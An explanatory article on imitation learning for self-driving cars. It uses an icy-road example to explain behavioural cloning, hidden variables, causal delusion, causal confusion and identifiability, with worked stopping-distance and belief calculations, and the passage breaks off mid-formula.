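# Learning to drive from demonstrations when the road may be icy and mistakes cannot be tried safely

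## How does a car learn to drive from demonstrations, and what does ice change?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of someone who already does it well. Driving was one of its early uses, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of how machines learn to act, cites work on it from 1989. A person drives while the vehicle records its sensor readings and the person's steering and pedal use. A learning system then looks for a rule that reproduces the driving. This can go wrong when the person acted on something the sensors missed. For example, a driver may have heard about ice on the morning forecast, while the camera shows an ordinary road. A car that goes too fast on ice cannot stop in time.

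### Copying a driver

A *demonstration* is a recorded drive by a driver called the *expert*. It consists of a sequence of situations, each paired with the action the expert took. A situation might be a camera image plus the current speed, and an action might be a steering angle or a choice of speed. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. The *imitator* is the learning system that copies the demonstrations.

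The simplest way to copy is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the expert's action. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out the procedure. Engineers cut the demonstrations into separate pairs of situation and action and shuffle them. A neural network takes in a situation and puts out a probability for each possible action. The training program compares those probabilities with what the expert did, a small batch of pairs at a time, and shifts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that makes the expert's actions more probable. The quantity it reduces, the loss, is

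$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{(s,a)} \ln \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $s$ is a recorded situation, $a$ is the action the expert took in it, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy $\pi$ gives to that action. A policy that gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that gave it 0.1 adds 2.30.

The logarithm is for convenience. If we treat the pairs as independent (they aren't quite, since one moment of a drive resembles the next), the probability of all the recorded actions is a product of many small probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the minus sign turns maximising into minimising. So the policy with the lowest loss is the one that assigns the highest probability to the recorded driving.

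When there are few enough situations to list, the car can learn without a neural network. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) describes how to find the best-fitting policy by counting. If the expert braked on 30 of 100 visits to the same situation, the policy brakes there with probability 0.3.

Much of the formula's appeal is that it has no term for collisions, comfort or arriving on time. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, needs a reward (a number that scores each outcome) and improves the policy by trial and error. Both requirements are hard to meet with a physical car. Pan, Cheng and colleagues faced both problems in *Deep AutoRally*, where they wanted a one-fifth-scale, 22 kg car to drive fast on dirt. A single poor decision could damage the car, so letting a half-trained policy experiment was expensive and dangerous. They also found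 it hard to write a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) for avoiding obstacles that took camera images as input. A human driver could show the car what to do instead. Their trained network avoided obstacles at 4 to 5 m/s and, in a separate task, drove around the track at about 6 m/s.

Basic behavioural cloning doesn't require the imitator to drive during training. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019) counts this as the method's strength but also calls the method brittle. The weakness is *covariate shift*, the difference between the situations in the training data and those the trained policy brings about. If the car drifts slightly towards the verge, where the expert rarely drove, the demonstrations offer little guidance, and the next action is likely to be worse than the last.

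Covariate shift is a different problem from ice. It comes from gaps in what the expert's drives cover, and it can arise even when the expert and the imitator see exactly the same things. The problem with ice would remain even if the expert had driven every road many times.

### A fact that only the driver has

The icy road example comes from *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022). In this thought experiment, human drivers who know the weather forecast slow down in icy conditions, even where no ice shows on the road. A self-driving car is trained on data from those drives but does not get the forecast. The paper's experiments used a simple gambling problem and simulated bodies, not cars.

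A human driver's advantage over the car on icy roads is mostly information, such as warnings of ice. Under the Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)*, British drivers should check the local forecast for these warnings in winter (rule 228) and drive slowly on ice (rule 231). According to Oxfordshire County Council, black ice can look like a glossy sheen, and sometimes a driver may not see it at all. Drivers can't rely on feel either, since *Winter Maintenance Performance Measurement Using Friction Testing* (Zein, 2009) reports a Swedish experiment which concluded that they are very poor at judging friction.

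Ice is a *hidden variable*, meaning that it affects the road and the expert's actions but the imitator does not observe it. Vuorio and colleagues write it as $\theta$ and assume that it stays the same throughout a drive. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since a patch of ice may cover only a small section of road. The imitator's *belief* is the probability it assigns to each value of the hidden variable. If one stretch of road in five is icy and the car has no other information, its belief that the road is icy should be 0.2.

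In imitation learning, it is not unusual for the expert to have information that the learner lacks, sometimes by design. For the fast-driving task, Pan and colleagues trained a network that had only a camera and on-board motion sensors, and one of the experts it copied was a computer controller that could also use satellite positioning. This presumably worked because the images showed most of what the controller knew about the car's position. With invisible ice, the learner's sensors provide no such information until the tyres have to grip.

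### Stopping on dry road and on ice

How much the missing fact matters depends on how far a car travels before it stops. During the reaction time $t$ it covers $vt$ at its initial speed $v$. After that the brakes slow it, and the limit is the *friction coefficient* $\mu$, the greatest braking force the tyres can produce divided by the car's weight. A force of $\mu$ times the weight gives a deceleration of $\mu g$, where $g$ is 9.81 m/s², so the mass of the car drops out. On a level road the total is

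$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}.$$

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed and shrinks in proportion to friction.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The car has two speeds, fast (20 m/s, or 72 km/h) and slow (8 m/s, or about 29 km/h). It can see 40 m ahead and reacts in 0.5 seconds. The friction coefficient is 0.8 on dry road and 0.1 on ice.

| Speed and surface | Reaction | Braking | Total | Obstacle 40 m ahead |
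|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, dry | 10 m | 25.5 m | 35.5 m | Stops in time |
| Fast, ice | 10 m | 203.9 m | 213.9 m | Hits it at 18.5 m/s |
| Slow, dry | 4 m | 4.1 m | 8.1 m | Stops in time |
| Slow, ice | 4 m | 32.6 m | 36.6 m | Stops in time |

The impact speed comes from a version of the braking formula in LibreTexts' *Sight Distance* that allows for a final speed above zero. The fast car on ice has 30 m left when it begins to brake, so the square of its speed at the obstacle is $20^2 - 2 \times 0.1 \times 9.81 \times 30$, or about 341. Even with full braking, the car hits the obstacle at about 18.5 m/s, only 1.5 m/s slower than when it began to brake.

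The mistakes are very unequal. Driving slowly on a dry road adds 7.5 seconds to every 100 m. Driving fast on ice does no harm if the road is clear, but if something is in the way, the car hits it at over 66 km/h.

The example's friction value of 0.8 for a dry road is reasonable. *Comparison of standardised roughness measurement methods and friction potential tests* (Müller and Müller) reports 2,080 emergency-braking measurements from a route around Berlin, each taken with the brakes pressed hard enough to trigger the anti-lock system. The friction coefficient ranged from 0.66 to 1.05 on dry asphalt and from 0.67 to 0.99 on dry concrete. The example has little margin, though, because at 0.66 the fast car would need about 41 m and would just fail to stop in time.

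The evidence for 0.1 on ice is weaker. The closest match is a table in *Tire friction and rolling resistance coefficients*, a page on an enthusiast's website, which gives a peak value of 0.10 and 0.07 for a sliding tyre. Road authorities' standards support it indirectly. Zein reports that Norway aims for friction levels of 0.15 and 0.25 on its quieter roads and 0.4 on busy ones, and that Sweden requires 0.20 to 0.35. These are targets for treated roads, and readings from different countries' devices are not directly comparable, but one would expect untreated ice to fall below them, as 0.1 does. The Highway Code also warns that stopping distances in ice or snow can be ten times greater than on dry roads, which is roughly consistent with the example, where the braking distance is eight times greater.

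At the sliding friction value of 0.07, even the slow car would need about 51 m to stop and would hit the obstacle at just under 4 m/s. Driving slowly is safe here only because the example assumes a higher friction value.

A single friction coefficient is a simplification. AASHTO's *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets* (1994), the design manual of the American state highway officials, notes that friction falls as initial speed rises and varies with the pressure, rubber and tread of the tyres. Müller and Müller found no significant effect of speed on any of their dry surfaces, so the simplification may not matter much on dry roads.

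The reaction time is the most generous of the assumptions. American road-design criteria allow a driver 2.5 seconds to perceive and react, according to the Federal Highway Administration. At 20 m/s, the car would travel 50 m in that time, further than it can see, before the brakes came on. A human expert with that reaction time should never choose fast on this road, even when it is dry. Published British figures are less cautious and closer to the example. Oxfordshire County Council's *Don't drive too close* gives a stopping distance of 53 m from 50 mph in dry conditions, while the formula with the example's values gives 43 m. It is better to read the example as describing an alert driver and a quick machine, with the same short delay for both so that ice is the only difference between them.

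### Two correct speeds and no way to tell them apart

Suppose that 20% of stretches are icy, and that the expert drives fast on 95% of dry stretches and 5% of icy ones. (Experts are sometimes overcautious, and sometimes miss the forecast.) To the car, an icy stretch and a dry one look the same. Counting then gives the best-fitting policy for a car that decides from its current view alone. The share of all stretches on which the expert drove fast is

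$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.77,$$

so the cloned policy drives fast with probability 0.77 everywhere, ice included.

Over 1,000 stretches, the expert drives fast on ice 10 times and the clone does so 154 times. The clone also crawls along 184 dry stretches, compared with the expert's 40. Both drive fast on 770 stretches in total, so an engineer who compared only the totals would see no difference. If the engineer made the clone always take the more probable action, it would drive fast on all 200 icy stretches.

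Letting the car choose any speed does not help either. For continuous actions, Santana describes a different loss, the squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's. The policy that minimises this loss outputs the average of the expert's actions, which here is 17.2 m/s, a speed the expert never drove. That is slower than necessary on a dry road, and on ice the car would hit the obstacle at about 15 m/s.

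More demonstrations do not fix this. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves a reassuring result about cloning with the logarithmic loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between the behaviour of the learned policy and the expert's, in a standard measure called squared Hellinger distance, is at most

$$\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies. Twice the data halves the bound. But the result requires the expert's own policy to be among the candidates, and for a car that cannot observe ice it isn't. Every candidate open to the car treats two stretches that look alike in the same way. Extra data only pins down the 0.77 to more decimal places.

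At its best, the clone has an average loss of about 0.54 per stretch. A car that could observe the ice would get down to 0.20, which is due to the expert's own inconsistency. No amount of training can close the gap of 0.34, because the clone can't observe whether there is ice.

The policy can use everything that has happened so far on the drive, an approach Vuorio and colleagues take. If the car braked a minute ago and barely slowed, the policy should treat ice as more likely. But with a memory, the car may also take its own fast driving as evidence that the road is dry, an error called *causal delusion*. And the memory holds useful evidence only if the car has done something that reveals the road's grip. *Exploration* means taking actions in order to learn what they do. It is safe in a video game, where a player who guesses wrong can start again. Human drivers explore on ice too, within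 narrow limits. Rule 231 of the Highway Code suggests checking the grip by choosing a safe place to brake gently. Braking hard for an obstacle at 20 m/s would also reveal whether the road was icy, but if it was, the car would crash.

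## Why would the car believe that an icy road is dry?

A cloned car without a memory drives too fast on ice because it averages the speeds demonstrated on icy and dry roads. A car that remembers the drive so far can instead mistake its own fast driving for a sign that there is no ice.

The car's reasoning is a causal delusion, the error of inferring a fact about the world from one's own uninformed action. For example, a driver who had missed the forecast could not tell whether the road was icy from how they chose to drive. Ortega and Braun described the error in 2010. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) identified its cause in *Shaking the foundations*, and Vuorio and colleagues applied their analysis to the icy road.

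### Where the delusion comes from

If the road's condition stays the same for a whole drive, each drive has several stretches that are either all icy or all dry. One drive in five is icy.

In the recordings, the expert's speed is good evidence about ice, because the expert has usually heard the forecast. After a fast first stretch, the expert drives the next one fast with probability 0.94, up from 0.77. A network with a memory will learn this pattern in training because doing so lowers the loss. On the second stretch, knowing the previous speed cuts the lowest achievable loss from 0.54 to 0.30, and a car that could observe the ice would reach 0.20. An engineer who checked the network on recordings held back from training would find the same improvement, because the network has become better at predicting the expert.

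When the car drives itself, the previous speed is one it chose. It had no evidence about the road on the first stretch, so it picked a speed at random, with the same odds on ice as on dry road. The network still treats that speed as if someone who knew the forecast had chosen it. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes the hidden assumption that an expert has taken every action so far and then hands over control. It calls the resulting habit of repeating past actions "latching". *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022), a plain-language account, gives the example of a car that starts to turn and keeps turning, so it drives in circles.

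### Two formulas for the belief

Let $h_t$ be the history of the drive up to moment $t$, that is, the situations $s_1, \dots, s_t$ and the actions $a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}$. As before, $\theta$ is the hidden variable, and $p(\theta)$ is its prior probability. The expert's policy is $\pi_E(a \mid s, \theta)$, which depends on $\theta$ because the expert knows about the ice. A *conditional policy* treats the imitator's own past actions as evidence about the hidden variable. Its belief is

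$$b_{\text{cond}}(\theta \mid h_t) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} p(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k, \theta)\, \pi_E(a_k \mid s_k, \theta).$$

An *interventional policy* updates its belief only from how the world responds to its actions:

$$b_{\text{int}}(\theta \mid h_t) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} p(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k, \theta).$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the values for ice and dry road must still be scaled to add up to 1. Both formulas include the factor $p(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k, \theta)$, which describes how the road responds, for example how likely a wheel is to slip at a given speed on ice. They differ only in $\pi_E(a_k \mid s_k, \theta)$, the probability that the expert would have taken the action that the car took.

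The two policies choose their next action in the same way. They mix what the expert would do on ice with what the expert would do on a dry road, in proportion to the belief:

$$\pi(a \mid h_t) = \sum_\theta b(\theta \mid h_t)\, \pi_E(a \mid s_t, \theta).$$

A cloned network contains no such formulas, but Vuorio and colleagues show that behavioural cloning with a memory produces the conditional policy when trained to its optimum.

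### What do(action) means

In causal inference, the notation do(action) marks an action that someone sets from outside, without using the hidden variable. We can learn only about the effects of an action set this way, while observing an action can also help us infer its causes.

Ortega and colleagues explain this with two closed boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. An imitator that doesn't know has to pick at random. If it treats its own pick like one of the expert's, it becomes certain, before opening the box, that the prize is inside. If it treats the pick as do(pick), the probability of a prize stays at one half until it opens the box.

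The same rule removes the expert's factor from the car's belief. Even if the car had a reason for its speed, such as a camera image in which the road looked dry, the belief already takes that image into account, so the speed adds no further evidence. If a human who knew the forecast took over, the car would be right to count that person's braking as evidence of ice.

Applying the rule requires knowing what causes what. Ortega and colleagues point out that the imitator would be right to be certain if picking a box decided where the prize went. But a car's speed does not make the road dry, so driving fast gives the car no reason to believe the road is dry.

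They also note that control engineers get the correct formula without thinking about causes. Engineers treat the controller as outside the model, so its actions are settings and never evidence. The mistake arises when a single model learns to predict both actions and the road's responses, and then starts to choose the actions.

### The icy road, worked through

Suppose that the car has driven one stretch fast, and leave aside for the moment how the tyres behaved. The conditional belief in ice is

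$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.05}{0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.01}{0.77} \approx 0.013.$$

The interventional belief is still 0.20, because the car has learned nothing about the road.

Now suppose that a wheel slipped on that stretch, and that a slip is five times as likely on ice as on a dry road (an invented figure, like the others in the example). The conditional belief in ice becomes $0.05/0.81 \approx 0.06$, and the interventional belief becomes $1.0/1.8 \approx 0.56$. If $b$ is the belief in ice, the chance of driving fast on the next stretch is $0.95 - 0.9b$.

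| History so far | Belief in ice, conditional | Belief in ice, interventional | Chance of fast next, conditional | Chance of fast next, interventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| One fast stretch, tyres not yet considered | 0.013 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| One fast stretch with a slip | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Two fast stretches with a slip on each | 0.017 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.17 |

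In the last row, the conditional car is more confident that the road is dry after its second slip than it was after the first, even though another slip should make ice seem more likely. This happens because each fast stretch divides its odds of ice by 19, while each slip multiplies them by only 5. If the car keeps driving fast, it approaches certainty that the road is dry, even if it slips on every stretch.

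The car can also mistakenly believe that a dry road is icy. If it happens to start slowly there, its conditional belief in ice jumps to 0.83, and it will probably keep crawling, which is a nuisance but doesn't cause a crash.

If the tyres give no information about whether the road is icy, the conditional car behaves exactly as if it had picked "dry" or "icy" at random at the start, with an 80% chance of "dry", and then copied the expert's driving for that condition all the way. On an icy drive of ten stretches, it drives fast on all ten with probability 0.48, compared with 0.07 for the car without a memory. Both drive fast on 77% of icy stretches on average. The memory makes fast driving on ice more persistent without making it more common, so a car that starts badly is unlikely to correct itself.

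The interventional policy is unsafe too. After one slip, it assigns ice a probability above 50% but still drives fast 45% of the time, because it imitates the expert in proportion to its belief and ignores how bad a crash would be. It also had to drive fast for the slip to happen.

### The five-armed bandit

The standard test of the theory is a gambling problem called a bandit, after the slot machine. Ortega and colleagues use a machine with five arms, and Vuorio and colleagues repeat their set-up. One arm, chosen at random with equal probability, pays out with probability 0.75, and each of the other arms pays out with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitator sees the expert's pulls and the payouts but is not told which arm is best.

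Its first pull is uniformly random. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if that arm is the best one, so the conditional formula multiplies the odds that the chosen arm is best, relative to any other arm, by six. A loss then divides those odds by three. Together, the pull and the loss double the odds, and the belief that the losing arm is best rises from 0.20 to 0.33. Under the interventional formula, the same loss lowers that belief to 0.08.

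Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of twenty pulls for each policy. In one conditional run, the imitator pulled the same wrong arm nineteen times and won five times. In another, it pulled a different wrong arm fourteen times, and in the third it found the best arm. In all three interventional runs, it tried several arms early and pulled the best one at least eight times in the last ten pulls. These six runs are only an illustration.

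In an experiment, Vuorio and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network (one with a memory) by behavioural cloning on games of 100 pulls, and repeated the training ten times. They generated new expert data for every training step, so overfitting to a small dataset can't explain the outcome. On the expert's games, the network's choices closely matched the conditional formula. Its choices still matched the formula when it played on its own, and it did much worse than the expert, so ordinary training was enough to produce the delusion.

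The delusion can also occur in settings more complex than a bandit. Swamy and colleagues had a simulated animal run at a target speed that the expert knew, while the learner could observe only whether the animal was running too fast or too slowly. The cloned policy performed worse when given the last five time steps than when given only the current one. Vuorio and colleagues found that clones with a memory failed in three simulated control tasks where an otherwise identical imitator, trained with the hidden variable, did well. However, they had added noise to these tasks, which encourages a clone to rely on the expert's actions. Neither study shows how common the delusion is.

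### Why a consistent expert makes it worse

The conditional belief combines evidence from the road with evidence from actions, which is worthless when the car chose those actions itself. The outcome depends on which evidence is stronger. In the example, a slip would have to be more than 19 times as likely on ice as on a dry road to outweigh the evidence from a single fast stretch.

The 19 comes from the expert's consistency (0.95 divided by 0.05). Suppose instead that the car copied a less consistent driver, who drove fast on 70% of dry stretches and 30% of icy ones. After one fast stretch with a slip, the car's conditional belief in ice would be 0.35 instead of 0.06. It would therefore be more cautious, with a 0.56 chance of driving fast again instead of 0.89. If the expert were perfectly consistent and never drove fast on ice, one fast stretch would reduce the belief in ice to zero, and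 no number of slips could raise it.

Noisy feedback from the road has the same effect, because each observation then carries less information. Vuorio and colleagues varied both kinds of randomness in the bandit and found that the conditional policy matched the expert only when the expert's choices were more random than the payouts. Swamy and colleagues found that, in their version of the bandit, a small change in the expert's error rate or in the feedback noise could determine whether the clone eventually matched the expert. In one failing case, the clone was still choosing no better than chance after 2,000 pulls. They consider this sensitivity a practical concern because it makes the failure hard to predict.

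Vuorio and colleagues also expect a large delusion when the hidden variable always affects the expert's behaviour but affects the environment's response only in some situations. Ice fits this condition well. An expert who has seen a forecast of ice drives more slowly for the whole trip, but the tyres respond differently to ice only when the car brakes, accelerates or turns hard enough to need the grip. On a long, straight, empty road, the car would keep mistaking its own speed for evidence that the road is dry, and it would get almost no evidence from the road itself to correct the mistake.

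Ortega and colleagues expect the delusion to be negligible if observations reveal the hidden variable clearly enough. On some roads, a thermometer and a good view of frost might be enough. Otherwise, they argue, the bias remains no matter how large the network is or how many demonstrations it learns from. The interventional formula would remove the bias, but to use it the car needs to know how icy and dry roads respond to its actions. Vuorio and colleagues get this knowledge by letting the imitator explore, while Ortega and colleagues instead have an expert label the situations that the imitator reaches.

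### Causal confusion is a different mistake

*Causal confusion* is a related problem with a very similar name, in which the imitator can see the true cause of the expert's action but relies on something else that merely goes along with the action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes the best-known example, in which two hypothetical networks learn to drive from camera images. One network's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the other's have the dashboard masked out. Both achieve a low loss in training. On the road, both can see pedestrians, but the first network brakes only when the light is already on, while the second brakes for the pedestrians.

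De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by printing the player's previous action as a small symbol on the screen of Atari games. In Pong, a clone given the symbol predicted held-out expert moves better than a clone without it, but played worse. They also cite results from Wang and colleagues, who trained a network to drive in the video game GTA V. The network predicted the expert better when it was given the car's past positions, but without them it drove nearly twice as far and had about half as many collisions (3.4 against 6.5). The collision counts varied a lot, so the difference in collisions is less impressive than it looks.

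In practice, the two mistakes can be hard to tell apart, since both produce a car that predicts the expert's actions well but repeats its own when it drives. De Haan and colleagues cite the driving system ChauffeurNet as an example of causal confusion, while Swamy and colleagues cite it as an example of latching caused by missing information. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether the environment contains a hidden variable, but notes that causal confusion can also be described with hidden variables. A useful test is to imagine giving the imitator everything the expert knew. If the car could observe the ice, its past speed would provide no further information about the road, and the delusion would disappear. The same change would not help the network with the dashboard, which went wrong even though it already had all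 the information it needed.

The distinction matters when reading newer work on robots with long memories, some of which is more encouraging. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well a robot's last action predicts its next one. Older policies trained on squared error were more repetitive than the expert. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, had the opposite fault and made too little use of the past. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that a longer memory often did no harm, given enough data and a suitable network. They add that nobody has yet rigorously established how much causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

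Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, are less optimistic. In a task where a robot enters a password, they trained the network to keep track of how many buttons it had pressed. Its count became more accurate on the expert's recordings, but on the robot's own attempts the count's accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. They blame the demonstrations, which cover too few of the histories that a robot can produce. In driving, *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still lists causal confusion as an open challenge. None of this settles the question of ice, because the demonstrators in the robot tasks had no extra information such as a forecast, and the robot could in principle work out what it needed from its own observations.

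The remedies also differ. Masking the dashboard fixes the network that relies on the brake light, but erasing the icy car's memory would at best return it to driving fast with probability 0.77 everywhere. It might not do even that, because the car's current speed still reflects what it has just been doing. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a policy trained to fly a drone learned to copy its last speed command. When its designers withheld the command, the policy relied on the measured speed instead. A car with no memory but a working speedometer could therefore still infer from its own speed that the road is dry.

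## When could demonstrations alone be enough?

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, allow only one value for it. The expert's overall rate of fast driving, 77%, is identifiable from recordings of speed, but the chance of a slip at 20 m/s on ice is not identifiable if no expert ever drove that fast on ice. To follow the interventional policy, the car needs to know what its actions would lead to on icy and dry roads and what the expert would do on each. It doesn't need to know either if it can observe a substitute for the forecast.

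### Observations that can stand in for the forecast

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out which observations are sufficient for a single decision. In their example, drones film highway traffic from above. The footage shows the speeds and positions of a car and the one in front, but not the front car's tail light, which the driver behind uses to decide whether to accelerate.

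They give a small numerical version in which every quantity is 0 or 1. Let $Z$ stand for the speeds and positions, $L$ for the tail light and $X$ for the driver's action. The score $Y$ is 1 if an odd number of the three equal 1, and 0 otherwise. A driver who can see the light always picks the $X$ that makes the number odd, and so scores 1. But the light is on half the time whatever $Z$ is, so knowing $Z$ alone doesn't help predict the right action. A clone that sees only $Z$ reproduces the recorded relation between $Z$ and $X$ perfectly but scores 0.5 on average.

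The general test uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. The tail light has one arrow to the driver's action $X$ and another to the score $Y$, which connects the two in a way that doesn't come from the action's effects. An imitator can match the expert's score for all the probabilities that fit the diagram if and only if it can observe a set of variables $Z$ that blocks every such connection. This means that $X$ and $Y$ must be independent given $Z$ once we delete all the arrows that leave $X$. The imitator can do this by cloning the expert using $Z$. If no such set exists, imitation may still work for particular probabilities.

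On the icy road, ice affects both the stopping distance and the forecast, and the forecast affects the driver's speed. Speed and stopping distance are therefore linked through ice, and demonstrations alone are enough if the car observes something that blocks this link. A car that received the forecast could match the expert, and so could a car with no forecast but a perfect ice detector. A camera image that looks the same on icy and dry roads is not enough.

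An imitator that lacks some of the driver's information can sometimes match the driver by combining several observations, even if none of them is enough alone. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who looks ahead and listens for the horns of cars behind and to the side. The imitator has no microphone, but with cameras facing forwards, backwards and sideways, it can work out from the positions of the other cars whether a horn would sound, and it matches the driver. Without the side camera, its average score in the paper's numerical example falls from 1 to 0.5.

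A car that imitates an expert can do worse by using everything it observes. Zhang and colleagues tested a highway example in which the imitator could also see a car on the left braking. That braking depended on the hidden tail light and on the weather, and the weather also affected the score. The expert had ignored the left-hand car, so a clone that used it made its own speed depend on the weather in a way the expert's speed did not. This clone's distribution of scores differed from the expert's by 0.29 (the sum of the differences in probability), compared with 0.002 for a clone that used only the front car's speed.

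Sometimes the imitator can match the expert's results without matching the expert's decisions. Zhang and colleagues show that this may be possible if the action affects the score only through a variable that the recordings include. The imitator then looks for a policy that reproduces the distribution of that variable. How useful this policy is depends on what the score includes. In the icy-road example, if the score counted only crashes, a car that drove fast on a random 5% of all stretches would match the expert's score perfectly, because both would drive fast on ice 10 times in 1,000 stretches. But the car would also crawl along 760 of the 800 dry stretches, while the expert crawls along 40.

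Checking the many decisions in a drive one at a time isn't enough. Kumor and colleagues construct a two-decision case that passes a standard causal test for sequences of actions, yet no imitator can score above 0.5, while the expert scores 1. The expert's first action depends on a hidden fact, and the second is right only in combination with the first. Their own criterion works backwards from the last decision, each time assuming that the imitator will make all the later ones. It also allows the imitator to get an early decision wrong if a later one cancels the effect. A later decision might make up for choosing the wrong lane, but slowing down on the second stretch of road does not undo a collision on the first.

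### What endless drives would reveal

Without a stand-in for the forecast, the car cannot match the expert from the first stretch. The best policy it can learn from recordings is the interventional policy. Vuorio and colleagues prove that demonstrations alone identify this policy under a strong assumption, *recurrence*, that every combination of situation and action occurs infinitely often within every drive. The proof also requires infinitely many drives and a hidden variable that stays the same throughout each drive.

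The proof estimates two quantities by counting events in each recorded drive $i$. Counting what followed each action in each state gives $\hat p_i(s' \mid s, a)$, the road's response on that drive, and counting the expert's choices in each state gives $\hat\pi_i(a \mid s)$. The drive doesn't need a label saying whether the road was icy, but the road condition must stay the same throughout. As every combination of state and action keeps recurring, both estimates become exact.

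Now the car sets out on a drive of its own. After some history $h_t$, it gives each recorded drive a weight according to how well that drive's road would explain what has just happened, and mixes the expert's choices in proportion:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid h_t) = \sum_i w_i\, \hat\pi_i(a \mid s_t), \qquad w_i \propto \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} \hat p_i(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k).$$

The weights, like the interventional formula, leave out the expert's probability of taking the car's actions. With enough recordings, the share of icy drives among them equals the prior probability of ice, so the mixture equals the interventional policy.

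Suppose 200 of 1,000 recorded drives are icy, and a wheel slips on half of fast icy stretches and a tenth of fast dry ones (these figures are also invented). The car drives one stretch fast and slips. Each icy recording gets a weight of 0.5 and each dry one 0.1, for totals of 100 and 80. The belief that the road is icy is then 100/180, or about 0.56, the same as the interventional formula gives.

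Careful drivers make this calculation impossible in practice. If each drive has ten stretches and the expert drives fast on 5% of icy ones, about 120 of the 200 icy drives contain no fast stretch, so the car cannot estimate from them how well those roads would explain its slip. Another 63 or so contain exactly one fast stretch, so the estimated chance of a slip is either 0 or 1. In principle, a 5% rate would be enough if the drives never ended. But real drives do end, sometimes because of a crash, and an expert who never drives fast on ice would leave no record of what happens at that speed, however long the drives were.

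The theorem's assumption is sufficient, but a weaker one could be enough in the icy-road example. The expert's speed is good evidence about ice, so using it to sort the ten-stretch drives into icy and dry would misclassify fewer than one in 10,000. The car could then pool the roughly 100 fast stretches from the 200 icy drives and estimate the chance of a slip quite well.

Vuorio and colleagues describe an algorithm along these lines in an appendix. One network summarises the hidden condition from a whole recorded drive, including the expert's actions. Two more networks use that summary to learn how the road responds and what the expert does. The road model then generates artificial drives in which the actions do not depend on the hidden condition. A final network learns from these drives to infer the condition from the road's response alone.

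This depends on assumptions that are harder to defend for real ice. Pooling works neatly when there are only two road conditions, but real grip varies continuously. The few fast icy stretches may also be atypical, for instance if drivers went fast because the ice was thin. Where the recordings contain no fast driving on ice, the model of the road has no data to base its predictions on, and the artificial drives would repeat any errors. Vuorio and colleagues expect this version to be harder to train than one that uses exploration.

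### When recordings need a supplement

In the first version of their paper, Vuorio and colleagues sort problems into three tiers by the data they require. Demonstrations are enough in the first tier, which requires recurrence, or something close to it, and a hidden variable that affects how the world responds. Ice meets the second condition because tyres slip on it. A driver's private reason for hurrying, such as being late for an appointment, does not, because the road responds the same way whether the driver is late or early.

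A problem moves to the second tier when the recordings cover too few combinations of situation and action. The imitator then also has to explore, which on a real icy road means risking the crash that the expert avoided. It must choose its exploratory actions without access to the hidden variable, so that the actions carry no information about that variable and the only evidence comes from how the road behaves. The imitator still needs the demonstrations, because exploration shows how the road behaves but not what the expert would do in response.

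In the third tier, the imitator needs *expert queries*, which means asking the expert what to do in a situation the imitator has reached. Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that exploration may not be enough if the expert's drives miss situations where the imitator needs guidance. They also note that Ortega and colleagues' query-based method still works when the world's response depends on more than the current situation, action and hidden variable. For example, how quickly a car stops could also depend on whether its brakes have overheated on a long descent, if the car has no record of their temperature.

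The icy road could belong to any of these tiers, depending on the recordings. If the expert drives sloppily and the recorded drives are very long, it belongs to the first. If the expert is careful, it belongs to the second, because the recordings contain no fast driving on ice. If the car starts to skid in a way the expert never did, it belongs to the third, because only an expert can tell the car what to do.

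### Catching up over a long drive

We could also ask for less than an exact match. A car might drive worse than the expert at first, and do as well once it has worked out what the road is like. Swamy and colleagues measure this with the average imitation gap,

$$\text{gap}(\pi, T) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right],$$

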